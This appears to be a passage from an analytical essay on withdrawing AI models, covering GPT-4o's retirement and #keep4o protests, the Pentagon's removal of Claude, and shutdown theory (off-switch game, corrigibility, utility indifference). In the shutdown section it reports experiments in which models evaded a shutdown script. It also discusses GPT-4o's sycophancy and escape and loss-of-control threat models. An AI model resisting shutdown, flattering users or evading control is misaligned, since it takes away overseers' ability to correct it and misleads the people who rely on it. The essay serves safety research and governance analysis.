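On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now had more personality and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI retired the model on schedule, 190 days after first removing it.

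The 0.1% figure means that 100,000 of every 100 million daily ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o. It seems to include people with free accounts, who couldn't select the model, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. It also doesn't measure how much each person relied on the model. Still, GPT-4o had been the default for everyone six months earlier, so most people had evidently managed without it.

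Posts under the hashtag peaked around the final retirement, when the model had few users left. A developer who judged dependence by the volume of protest would have concluded that dependence was growing. The August protest succeeded and the larger one in February did not, perhaps because by February users had had six months to move, two weeks' notice and better alternatives. OpenAI changed all of these between its two attempts to retire the model, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

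GPT-4o is also the recent case that most resembles the withdrawal of a misaligned model. Its April 2025 update was notoriously sycophantic, and OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a public post that was later deleted. But OpenAI didn't mention a fault in its retirement notice and kept GPT-4o available to software developers, which would be odd if it considered the model dangerous.

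OpenAI eased the transition by making its newer models more like the old one. It says feedback from people who liked GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is sensible if people missed the model's style, but it could backfire if the flaw is part of what they miss. If the clinics complained that a repaired office model wrote untidy reports full of admitted errors, its developer would be under pressure to make the reports tidy again.

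### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts published on X under #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described dependence on it for work, and about 6% expressed both. One person who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Another had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

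Many people were angry about the way OpenAI had removed the model. Lai scored each post for how strongly it described a loss of choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice weakly or not at all. Thirty-one posts is a small sample, and people who write "forced" may already be more inclined to write about rights. But if the pattern holds, a developer could reduce resistance by changing how it withdraws a model, even if users missed the model just as much.

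Two other studies looked at the same protest. Wu's covers a much longer period, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compares 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours.

| Study | Posts | Period | Attachment or trust | Work or daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% | 13% |
| Wu | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% | 5% |
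| Naito, English | 76 | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% | 7% |
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% | 4% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Wu's figures are shares of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, and they count only posts that gave attachment or daily use as a reason for keeping the model. The AI model's sorting has so far been checked on only 200 of those posts, and only for the reasons people gave. Naito put each post in a single category, choosing the more emotional one when in doubt, which would raise the figures for attachment. Naito's second coder was GPT-5, the model people were complaining about.

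All three studies found more attachment than practical dependence, but this doesn't show that attachment was more common among GPT-4o's users. A company whose software broke in August would probably have called OpenAI or changed a setting, whereas someone who had lost a confidant had good reason to post about it publicly. The hashtag also drew mainly committed supporters, who wrote about four posts per account in Lai's sample and almost ten in Wu's.

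Lai saw few posts about moving to another service, and Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (staying to complain). In Lai's account, people who believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT could not take it elsewhere, so they protested. This is plausible, but the same problem applies here. The sample would probably miss people who had happily switched to another chatbot, since they would have had little reason to post under #keep4o.

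Naito attributes the large difference between Japanese and English posts to culture, arguing that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. The difference could also reflect who uses X in each country, or the difficulty of classifying the many memes and jokes in the English posts. Withdrawing a model worldwide can therefore go smoothly in one country and badly in another.

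Naito concludes, much as Collingridge did, that developers and regulators have only a short time to act, because once users are attached to a model, they experience even a safety improvement as the loss of a companion. Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during deployment and letting the old and new models overlap. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o six months later partly contradicts Naito's argument, since attachment delayed the withdrawal and made it more painful but didn't prevent it.

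### Attempts to keep or rebuild GPT-4o

OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so users couldn't save a copy as they had with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Wu's data, 976 posts (3.5% of those that made a demand) called for ways to preserve the model or run it independently, including open weights and installation on users' own computers.

Others could reach GPT-4o through the API, but this was only a partial substitute. The API version that tracked the model in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The latest remaining version dated from November 2024, so it lacked any later changes that users had grown used to.

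Users can also try to rebuild a character on another model, as Reddit users did with their "spores". Lai describes earlier research on users of Soulmate, a companion app that its operator shut down. Some of them tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. This felt natural to users who saw the companion as an idea or a set of data, while those who saw it as part of the app considered it dead.

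None of these studies measured how well such reconstructions worked. Even a good reconstruction would differ from a copy of the weights, because it could imitate GPT-4o's manner without reproducing its behaviour in a crisis. A habit of missing danger signs might not carry over, but flattery probably would, since it is part of the character that people were trying to recreate.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

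Claude reached the US military through a partnership that Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir announced in November 2024, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to analyse information, plan operations and write software. It also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets.

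In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials ordered Claude's removal because they objected to these limits in the contract, not because of misalignment, in which a model pursues outcomes that its developer or users didn't intend.

The military had no ready substitute for Claude at first. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official conceded in mid-February that competing models "are just behind". A few days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems.

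On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers from hostile countries. The same day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* reports that the order took effect immediately but gave departments already using Claude six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the campaign.

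The formal designation followed in the first week of March. The Pentagon said it was "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026, *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk*), but removing the model took much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations to something else (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). Some parts of the military were quicker. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

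A Reuters investigation published in Air Force Times found many people reluctant to stop using Claude when told to. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they still used Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

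Their reasons included most of the sources of dependence described earlier. Developers would lose the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Scientific American reported that replacing the model was simple, and that the hardest part was reworking everything people had built around it. A contractor thought Claude was the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

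Staff showed little sign of having lost skills. Some went back to querying large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel, which was slower but which they still knew how to do. Claude had been available to the military for less than two years. An organisation that had used a model for ten years, and hired most of its staff in that time, might find it much harder to go back.

The hope of a settlement made delay rational. If an order might be reversed, an office that obeys quickly pays to remove the model and may then have to pay to reinstall it. The courts kept this hope alive. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reported that a judge ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not punish Anthropic with the wider blacklisting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the opposite result from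 an appeals court on 25 September. The blacklisting rested on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate cases. OpenAI's reversal of its withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 may also have led users to think that a withdrawal is negotiable.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six-month limit expired at the end of August, before the work was finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as calling the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. On 5 October an official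 announced that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The whole process took 220 days. At the average pace up to 10 September, the last tenth would have taken about 22 more days, and the announcement came 25 days after that date. There is no sign in these figures that the last part was especially hard to move, though Michael did not specify what the 90% measured. The removal was also faster than one contractor had feared. The chief executive of RunSafe Security had told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

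### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, gave a different account. According to Genbeta's summary, Claude was still part of Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and the military used it until late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. 吳賜山 (2026) also summarises the BBC's report, in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, but says this use ended in early October.

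The two accounts conflict only over Maven. If 10% of the work had yet to move on 10 September, Claude could still have been supporting operations against Iran outside Maven. Michael had reason to describe the transition as quick and painless, and the BBC's sources may have had old or second-hand information. Or Maven's main functions may have moved to other models while some older workflows still used Claude. Without records of which model handled which request, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and a senior official might not know either.

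Michael and the users also disagreed about quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. The complaints in the Reuters investigation came earlier in the phase-out, so both accounts could be accurate if the substitutes later improved. If so, waiting made the switch easier, contrary to Collingridge's dilemma.

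A workplace ban on a model can leave demand for it intact. One US official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home, where they can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That comparison isn't a fair test of the models, because the government's platform also lacked features such as AI agents.

### Ordinary software that people keep using

Many organisations are slow to give up software even when they know it is dangerous. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers take over servers, and its maintainers soon published a repaired version. Four years later, about 13% of the year's Log4j downloads, or roughly 40 million, were still of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components.

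As with AI models, automated downloads inflate this figure, but it is still striking because the repaired version is free, does the same job, and is usually easy to switch to. The old version persists because many projects get Log4j indirectly, as part of another component, and nobody on the team has checked which version it is. These users don't really depend on the vulnerable version and would hardly notice if it were replaced.

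Owners of Windows 10 computers usually do know. Microsoft ended regular support in October 2025, but the computers kept working, and many did not meet the hardware requirements for Windows 11. Replacing a working computer costs money, so Microsoft offered another year of security updates to people who weren't ready.

In both cases the developer stopped maintaining the old version but could not switch it off, whereas OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone on a date it chose. An open-weight office model would be more like Log4j, since a clinic's software supplier could keep using the flawed version without ever deciding to. The model could also be harder to fix than Log4j, because a retrained version may behave differently in many small ways and a careful clinic would have to test it again before using it.

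### Delay, cost and impossibility

In both AI cases the withdrawal succeeded, although people's dependence on the model delayed it and made it harder. Neither case, then, shows that people can't give up a model they depend on.

The delays were moderate. Protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months, and the Pentagon missed its deadline by about five weeks. Whether such delays matter depends on what the model does in the meantime. Six more months of flattery is bad for some users, but a model that tampers with intelligence reports could cause a disaster in that time. An authority that discovered such tampering would presumably not allow a six-month phase-out, and staff who knew the reason might not want one.

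The losses are harder to measure, and they fell on different people. The military lost working time and had to rebuild software, but it had a large budget to absorb this. Some of GPT-4o's users lost what they regarded as a friend, which OpenAI couldn't compensate them for. A developer or minister who expects such losses may decide not to attempt a withdrawal. Such decisions would leave little public trace, so comparing known withdrawals probably makes dependence look easier to overcome than it is.

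Conditions in both cases also made it easier to withdraw the models. Companies hosted them centrally, so a few organisations could end access without visiting every user's computer. Substitutes existed, or became good enough within months. The Pentagon could give orders to its own staff and penalise contractors who ignored them, but a developer has no such power over a thousand independent clinics that run their own copies.

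A real case could be easier or harder, depending on the complaint against the model. Pentagon staff had no safety reason to stop using Claude, and many thought the order was pointless. They might have moved faster if someone had shown them that the model was sabotaging their work. But a flaw like the office model's doesn't show in daily use, so clinics would have to trust someone else's account of the harm over their own experience of a tool that seems to work well.

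The availability of substitutes is the condition most likely to fail. The Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT and Grok because it objected to Anthropic's terms, which other companies didn't share. If the problem were a flaw caused by a common way of training models, or one that rival firms had copied through distillation, the obvious replacements might have it too. The clinics would then have to do without such models until somebody built a sound one, and they would need staff who could still write reports themselves.

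## Which control and shutdown assumptions fail when nothing has escaped

OpenAI and the Pentagon both knew which model they wanted to remove and which companies were running it, and there is no sign that either model resisted. Research on shutdown has mostly focused on how to build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off. That matters a great deal after an escape, but a clinic's copy of the office model could be built to obey any shutdown command and still run for years because nobody at the clinic gives one.

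### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead (U) or presses the switch (0).

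Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who knows the true value, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 6 on average. It therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. In general, the robot's incentive to leave the decision to the human is

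Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

But people make mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to bypass anyone who is wrong more than 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to wait for a human who might choose wrongly.

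Later work found further limits to the original result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that a robot can have new reasons to disable its off switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what is best for the human, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

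Deference can also make a robot less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off for designers, since a robot that is too uncertain asks too often to be much help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who sells the robot to customers the designer has never met. Making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers its value to those customers, and the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. If customers prefer robots that ask less often, demand could favour less deferential machines, though nobody seems to have measured this.

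The game has one human and one robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work. But the office model affects more people than the person at the switch. In the earlier example, a group of clinics saved $300,000 over three years by keeping the flawed model, while its patients lost $1.2 million in missed treatment. U, the value of continuing compared with switching off, is +$300,000 for the clinics and −$900,000 for the clinics and patients combined. A perfectly rational clinic manager would therefore leave the model on, and it would keep running even if it were perfectly deferential.

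### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already named the general problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems.

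They studied a small version of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal, U_N, and a goal that rewards shutting down, U_S. The task is to combine them so that the agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. has no reason to prevent the press;
3. has no reason to cause the press;
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

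Choosing the right reward for shutting down is hard. If the reward is too low, the agent will try to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers press the button.

One proposed solution, *utility indifference*, adds a correction to the shutdown goal so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. For each action a, the correction is

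f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

An agent built this way shuts down when told to, and it won't sacrifice anything just to make someone more or less likely to press the shutdown button. But it also won't put any effort into keeping its successors obedient. If it were writing software for construction machinery, for example, it would leave out the stop function to save even the slightest effort.

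It also has an odd incentive to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. It values every action as though the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads. It therefore values building the arm at 10 and chooses that over watching.

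Soares and colleagues concluded they had no solution, but others have since made progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method that works with any goal and meets all the requirements except the one about other agents, which an extension addresses. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that provably meets a set of corrigibility criteria without requiring the robot to be unsure what people want.

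Even a complete solution would cover only the agents that the machine itself builds. When a hobbyist compresses the office model or a software firm fine-tunes it, people build the successor, and their changes could remove the model's willingness to stop.

Control also depends on whose command counts. Soares and colleagues wrote about "programmers", as if one group built and ran the system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and a user may all have a claim on how an agent behaves. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. A clinic that lawfully runs its own copy looks like a legitimate authority, so a corrigible copy would obey the clinic's instruction to keep working.

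### A willing machine that nobody stops

If an operator tries to stop a copy with probability p, and the copy obeys with probability q, the copy stops with probability p × q. Work on corrigibility can raise q to 1, but if only 30% of operators try to stop their copies, only 30% of copies will stop.

The evidence that current models resist shutdown is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answering a series of questions learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Some found a way to keep answering. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of this behavior fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3 but was still 72% for Grok 4. The review warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task on which most of this behavior came from one of thirteen models. Newer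 models have also replaced these three. The scenario doesn't depend on models resisting shutdown, but resistance would make spread by demand more dangerous, since even an operator who wants to stop a model might fail.

### Eight assumptions behind a shutdown plan

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who say anyone can just switch a computer off are assuming that someone will notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Shutdown theory, emergency planning and ordinary software practice add further assumptions, for a total of eight. Some of these hold for a *hosted* model, which people use through servers belonging to its developer or a partner, but fail for an open-weight model.

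The assumption that a breach will trigger an alarm comes from planning for escapes. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss-of-control event as an AI evading its creators and acquiring resources to copy itself and gain power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security around model weights. Both make sense if the weights are supposed to stay where they are. An escaping model might leave traces such as odd network traffic or an unexplained cloud account, but when a clinic's supplier downloads the office model, it is an ordinary download with no breach to detect.

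Some definitions of loss of control would cover the office model anyway. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill whose definition includes an AI pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend. But under any definition, someone has to notice the problem. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, without any breach, because it could watch how people were using the model. Nobody can watch all the use of an open-weight model, so the assumption that someone will notice fails more badly there.

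Even good monitoring may not produce a clear moment of alarm. The research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of whether AI systems that help build their successors stay cooperative. In the model, control was lost gradually, with no single decisive event. Observed misbehaviour usually rose with actual misbehaviour, but every safe path had an unsafe one that looked almost the same. The parameters are rough estimates and the model doesn't include customers, but a flaw that spreads through thousands of separate purchases seems even less likely to produce a decisive event.

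Most shutdown theory implicitly assumes that one operator runs the system. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people who found a bug could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". This is still roughly true of hosted models, though the "one operator" can be a few companies, as when Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies. It is plainly false of popular open-weight models.

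Much technical work on AI control also assumes that the operator wants to limit the risk. This is a reasonable focus, because precautions only help if operators take them. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even if a developer publishes filters for harmful inputs and outputs alongside a model's weights, anyone running the model can trivially disable them. A clinic might do so because a filter keeps blocking questions about overdoses. The company behind a hosted model can keep its filters on, but it also earns money from the model.

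Removing a model also requires finding its copies and having authority over them. The developer of a hosted model usually meets both conditions. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of the copies, and a permissive licence like WizardLM-2's may leave the developer no right to forbid them. Casper and colleagues add that an open-weight model often passes through many modifiers and distributors in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. Without new legal powers, nobody has authority over all the copies.

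The assumption that the consequences of stopping are bearable can fail for either kind of model. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to stop it because there is no workable alternative. The consequences of giving up GPT-4o and Claude turned out to be bearable, but a hospital with no other way to produce its records would face much worse ones.

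The assumption that a corrected version replaces the old one comes from online software, where the company updates the copy everyone uses. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

Finally, developers test a model before release and hope the results still apply afterwards. Fine-tuning can make a model worse by accident, as described earlier, and Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The same can happen to hosted models if customers can fine-tune them through an API. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers deliberately retrain a model to be harmful before releasing it, to see how bad it could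 become. This helps against misuse, but it wouldn't necessarily show what a well-meaning software firm might do to the model by accident.

| Assumption | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A breach gives the alarm | Fails, but the operator can monitor use | Fails badly |
| One operator runs the system | Mostly holds | Fails completely |
| The operator wants to limit the risk | Partly holds | Holds for some operators and fails for others |
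| All copies can be found | Holds for copies in use, but nobody can prove that no others exist | Fails badly for small-scale use, less so for large-scale use |
| Someone has authority over all copies | Mostly holds | Fails badly |
| Stopping is affordable | Fails where dependence is deep | Fails where dependence is deep |
| A corrected version replaces the old one | Holds | Fails badly |
| Tests on the released model hold for its derivatives | Fails if customers can fine-tune it | Fails, by an amount that varies |

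### The contested entries

Some people would dispute that anyone can find every copy of even a hosted model. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Training spreads many copies of the weights over different chips and saves more along the way. The largest open-weight models are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could secretly keep a copy, and one that hadn't would struggle to prove it.

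Barnett asks whether rival governments could trust each other to have given up a dangerous model, which requires near certainty that no copy remains. To stop clinics from using a hosted office model, the developer only has to stop answering their requests, since a forgotten copy in its archive does no harm as long as nobody runs it.

For open-weight models, by contrast, finding the copies may be easier than it sounds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities much less widely than the weights themselves, because running the model at scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford and that typically sit in large data centres. A government could intervene at those data centres. This would stop working if people learned to run large models across a decentralised network of small computers, which some groups are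 trying to do.

Barnett notes, however, that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A service with a million users still needs a data centre that officials can visit, but a single clinic may need only a machine in a cupboard. The argument from data centres is also weaker for small models, and most of the open-weight downloads described earlier were of models small enough to run on modest hardware.

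The affordability entries are the same in both columns, but hosting could make the decision to shut a model down harder. When a company turns off a hosted model, every user loses it at once and knows whom to blame. Operators of an open-weight model can each stop when it suits them. A clinic, for instance, could stop after training its staff on a replacement. The single operator who can stop everything may therefore have the strongest reason to hesitate. But that operator can also plan the withdrawal, as OpenAI did on its second attempt to retire GPT-4o, while a thousand separate operators may each wait for someone else to go first.

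Defenders of open models could also object to the entry on motives. Organisations that run a model themselves suffer from its mistakes, whereas a company hosting one gets paid for each request whether the answer is good or bad. This objection is fair for flaws that hurt the operator, since a bank whose model loses the bank's own money will find out and want to stop. It is much less persuasive for the office model, whose flaw mostly hurts patients.

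### A thousand operators

Suppose that 1,000 operators each run one copy of the office model. The developer asks them all to stop, and each complies with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. That would be a remarkably successful withdrawal, but the expected number of copies still running is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The chance that every copy stops is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

or about 0.004%. For even a 50% chance that every copy stops, each operator would have to comply with a probability of about 0.9993.

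Asking again helps, but probably less each time, because the operators who didn't comply are more likely to be the ones who depend most on the model, don't believe the warning or never received it. If half of the remaining operators comply with each further request, about five copies remain after the second request and two or three after the third. If the operators who didn't comply were a random selection, the second request would leave only 0.1 copies on average.

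Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. Suppose instead that ten cloud companies each run 100 of the copies, and each company complies with a probability of 0.99. The expected number left running is still 10, but the chance that all of them stop rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In the other 10% or so of cases, at least 100 keep running. Concentration therefore makes a complete shutdown much more likely. But hundreds of operators could also refuse together if, for example, a trade association told its members that the warning was exaggerated.

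The figures cover only running copies, not stored files. An operator can comply with a withdrawal request in good faith and still have the weights in a backup, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was back on Hugging Face within little more than a week. If ten remaining copies doubled every month, there would be more than 1,000 again after seven months. If demand persists, the withdrawal effort may have to continue indefinitely.

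### When most copies are enough

Whether ten remaining copies matter depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. In the earlier example, the office model cost one group of clinics and its patients $500,000 a year. If 1,000 such groups use it, the annual loss is $500 million, and removing 99% of the copies reduces that to $5 million. This is still bad for the patients of the remaining ten groups, but health inspectors and courts already deal with problems of that size.

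Removing most copies sometimes helps even more than this. If every clinic in a region uses the model, its omissions may come to look normal, because no one has complete records to compare them with. Once half the clinics have stopped using it, comparing their records with those of the other half could expose the flaw. A shared model can also make many organisations fail in the same way at the same time, a danger that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses. That danger is much smaller in a region where only one clinic in a hundred uses the model.

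Removing most copies of a model is not enough when a single copy could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each running copy independently has a 1% chance per year of causing one. With 1,000 copies, a catastrophe within the year is almost certain. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Removing 99% of the copies prevents most of the danger, but no government would accept the remaining risk. Nothing suggests that the office model is dangerous in this way. Barnett is writing about models that could cause large-scale harm themselves, help develop others that could, or do either after someone modifies them. One small group with a single copy might be enough to cause such harm, so Barnett rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

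*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss-of-control incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI works against human control, and accidental ones, which result from how people and systems interact. Accidental incidents include people becoming so dependent on their AI systems that they can't collectively decide to shut them off. Gruetzemacher argues that in both cases responders can contain a system without eradicating it, but must remove the threat before they relax the containment.

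An adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once efforts to shut it down ease, so every copy matters. The leftover copies of the office model will not restart themselves. If somebody restarts one, it will write misleading reports only for that person. A copy could do more harm if the model was hiding worse aims behind good behaviour, or if a derivative has acquired such aims. People who ignore the last few copies because of how the original model behaved are therefore relying on the assumption about tests and derivatives, which is one of those that fail.

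### What defenders gain when copies run in the open

Defenders have some advantages when a model spreads through demand. An escaped system would have good reason to hide, but a clinic using the model has an address, a regulator and a contract with its software supplier, and it isn't trying to outwit anyone. A letter with convincing evidence might be enough to make it stop. Large-scale use also tends to need data centres, so a modest number of companies may account for most of the use of a large model, even when they hold only a small share of the copies.

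Models with published weights are also easier to study. Casper and colleagues, who also detail the difficulties of open-weight models, note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model near the frontier. Anyone who suspects the office model can download the same version the clinics started from and test it for as long as necessary, without the developer's permission. With a hosted model, outsiders see only the answers, and they lose access to those when the developer retires the model.

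Lasting access to AI models is valuable because tests improve. EleutherAI's model predicted that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in an unchanged AI system, and the group found some support for this in Anthropic's published documents. It recommends preserving old models, audit methods and a record of how people used the models, so that researchers can apply new tests to old systems. A popular open-weight model is more or less preserved already by the copies people keep. Those copies make the model harder to withdraw, but they also let researchers work out years later what was wrong with it.

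These advantages depend on somebody using them. Researchers found abuse images in the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 because they searched a public dataset, but people have little reason to investigate a model whose reports all look complete. Operators can also be hard to find in practice, since some rename a model, as OctoAI did, and others keep their version private, as the clinics' software firm does. Researchers who test the original may therefore miss a flaw that only the clinics' version has.

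The reply is strongest for harms that add up across copies. The operators who are easy to find probably account for most of the use, so persuading them would remove most of the harm. The reply is much weaker when one copy is enough to cause the harm, because the remaining copies will tend to belong to people who never got the message, didn't believe it, or preferred not to be found.

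## Whether wide adoption of a misaligned system amounts to loss of control

If the office model cost clinics and their patients $500 million a year, it would be a scandal, but governments would still govern. To get from a scandal to a loss of control takes an argument with five premises:

1. People widely adopt a capable system that is misaligned.
2. They miss the flaw, or they notice it and put up with it.
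3. Most copies and derivatives keep the flaw.
4. When people try to reverse the spread, it is too late or costs too much.
5. The combined behaviour of the copies removes human control, rather than causing harm that stays within bounds.

The argument works only if all five steps are true. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone can find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. But that figure would be for one model, and companies release many every year.

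### The premises about spread and reversal

People have adopted flawed systems on a large scale, including the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. There is less evidence that they have done so with systems that are both capable and seriously misaligned, since most of the open-weight models people download are small and GPT-4o's flaws were fairly mild.

The GPT-4o case also supports the premise that people miss a flaw or tolerate it, since OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy and many users later wanted to keep the model. However, people mostly tolerate flaws that seem harmless. The more dangerous a flaw is, the less likely they are to accept it once they know about it, so this premise and the one about losing control are less likely to both hold. The argument is strongest for a flaw that stays hidden, or for one that is minor in each copy but serious in total.

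Experiments with fine-tuning and distillation show that flaws can survive copying and that training on good examples can remove them. Nobody has followed a flaw through a real family of models. It seems safe to assume that exact copies and light adaptations usually keep a flaw, but heavily retrained versions may not.

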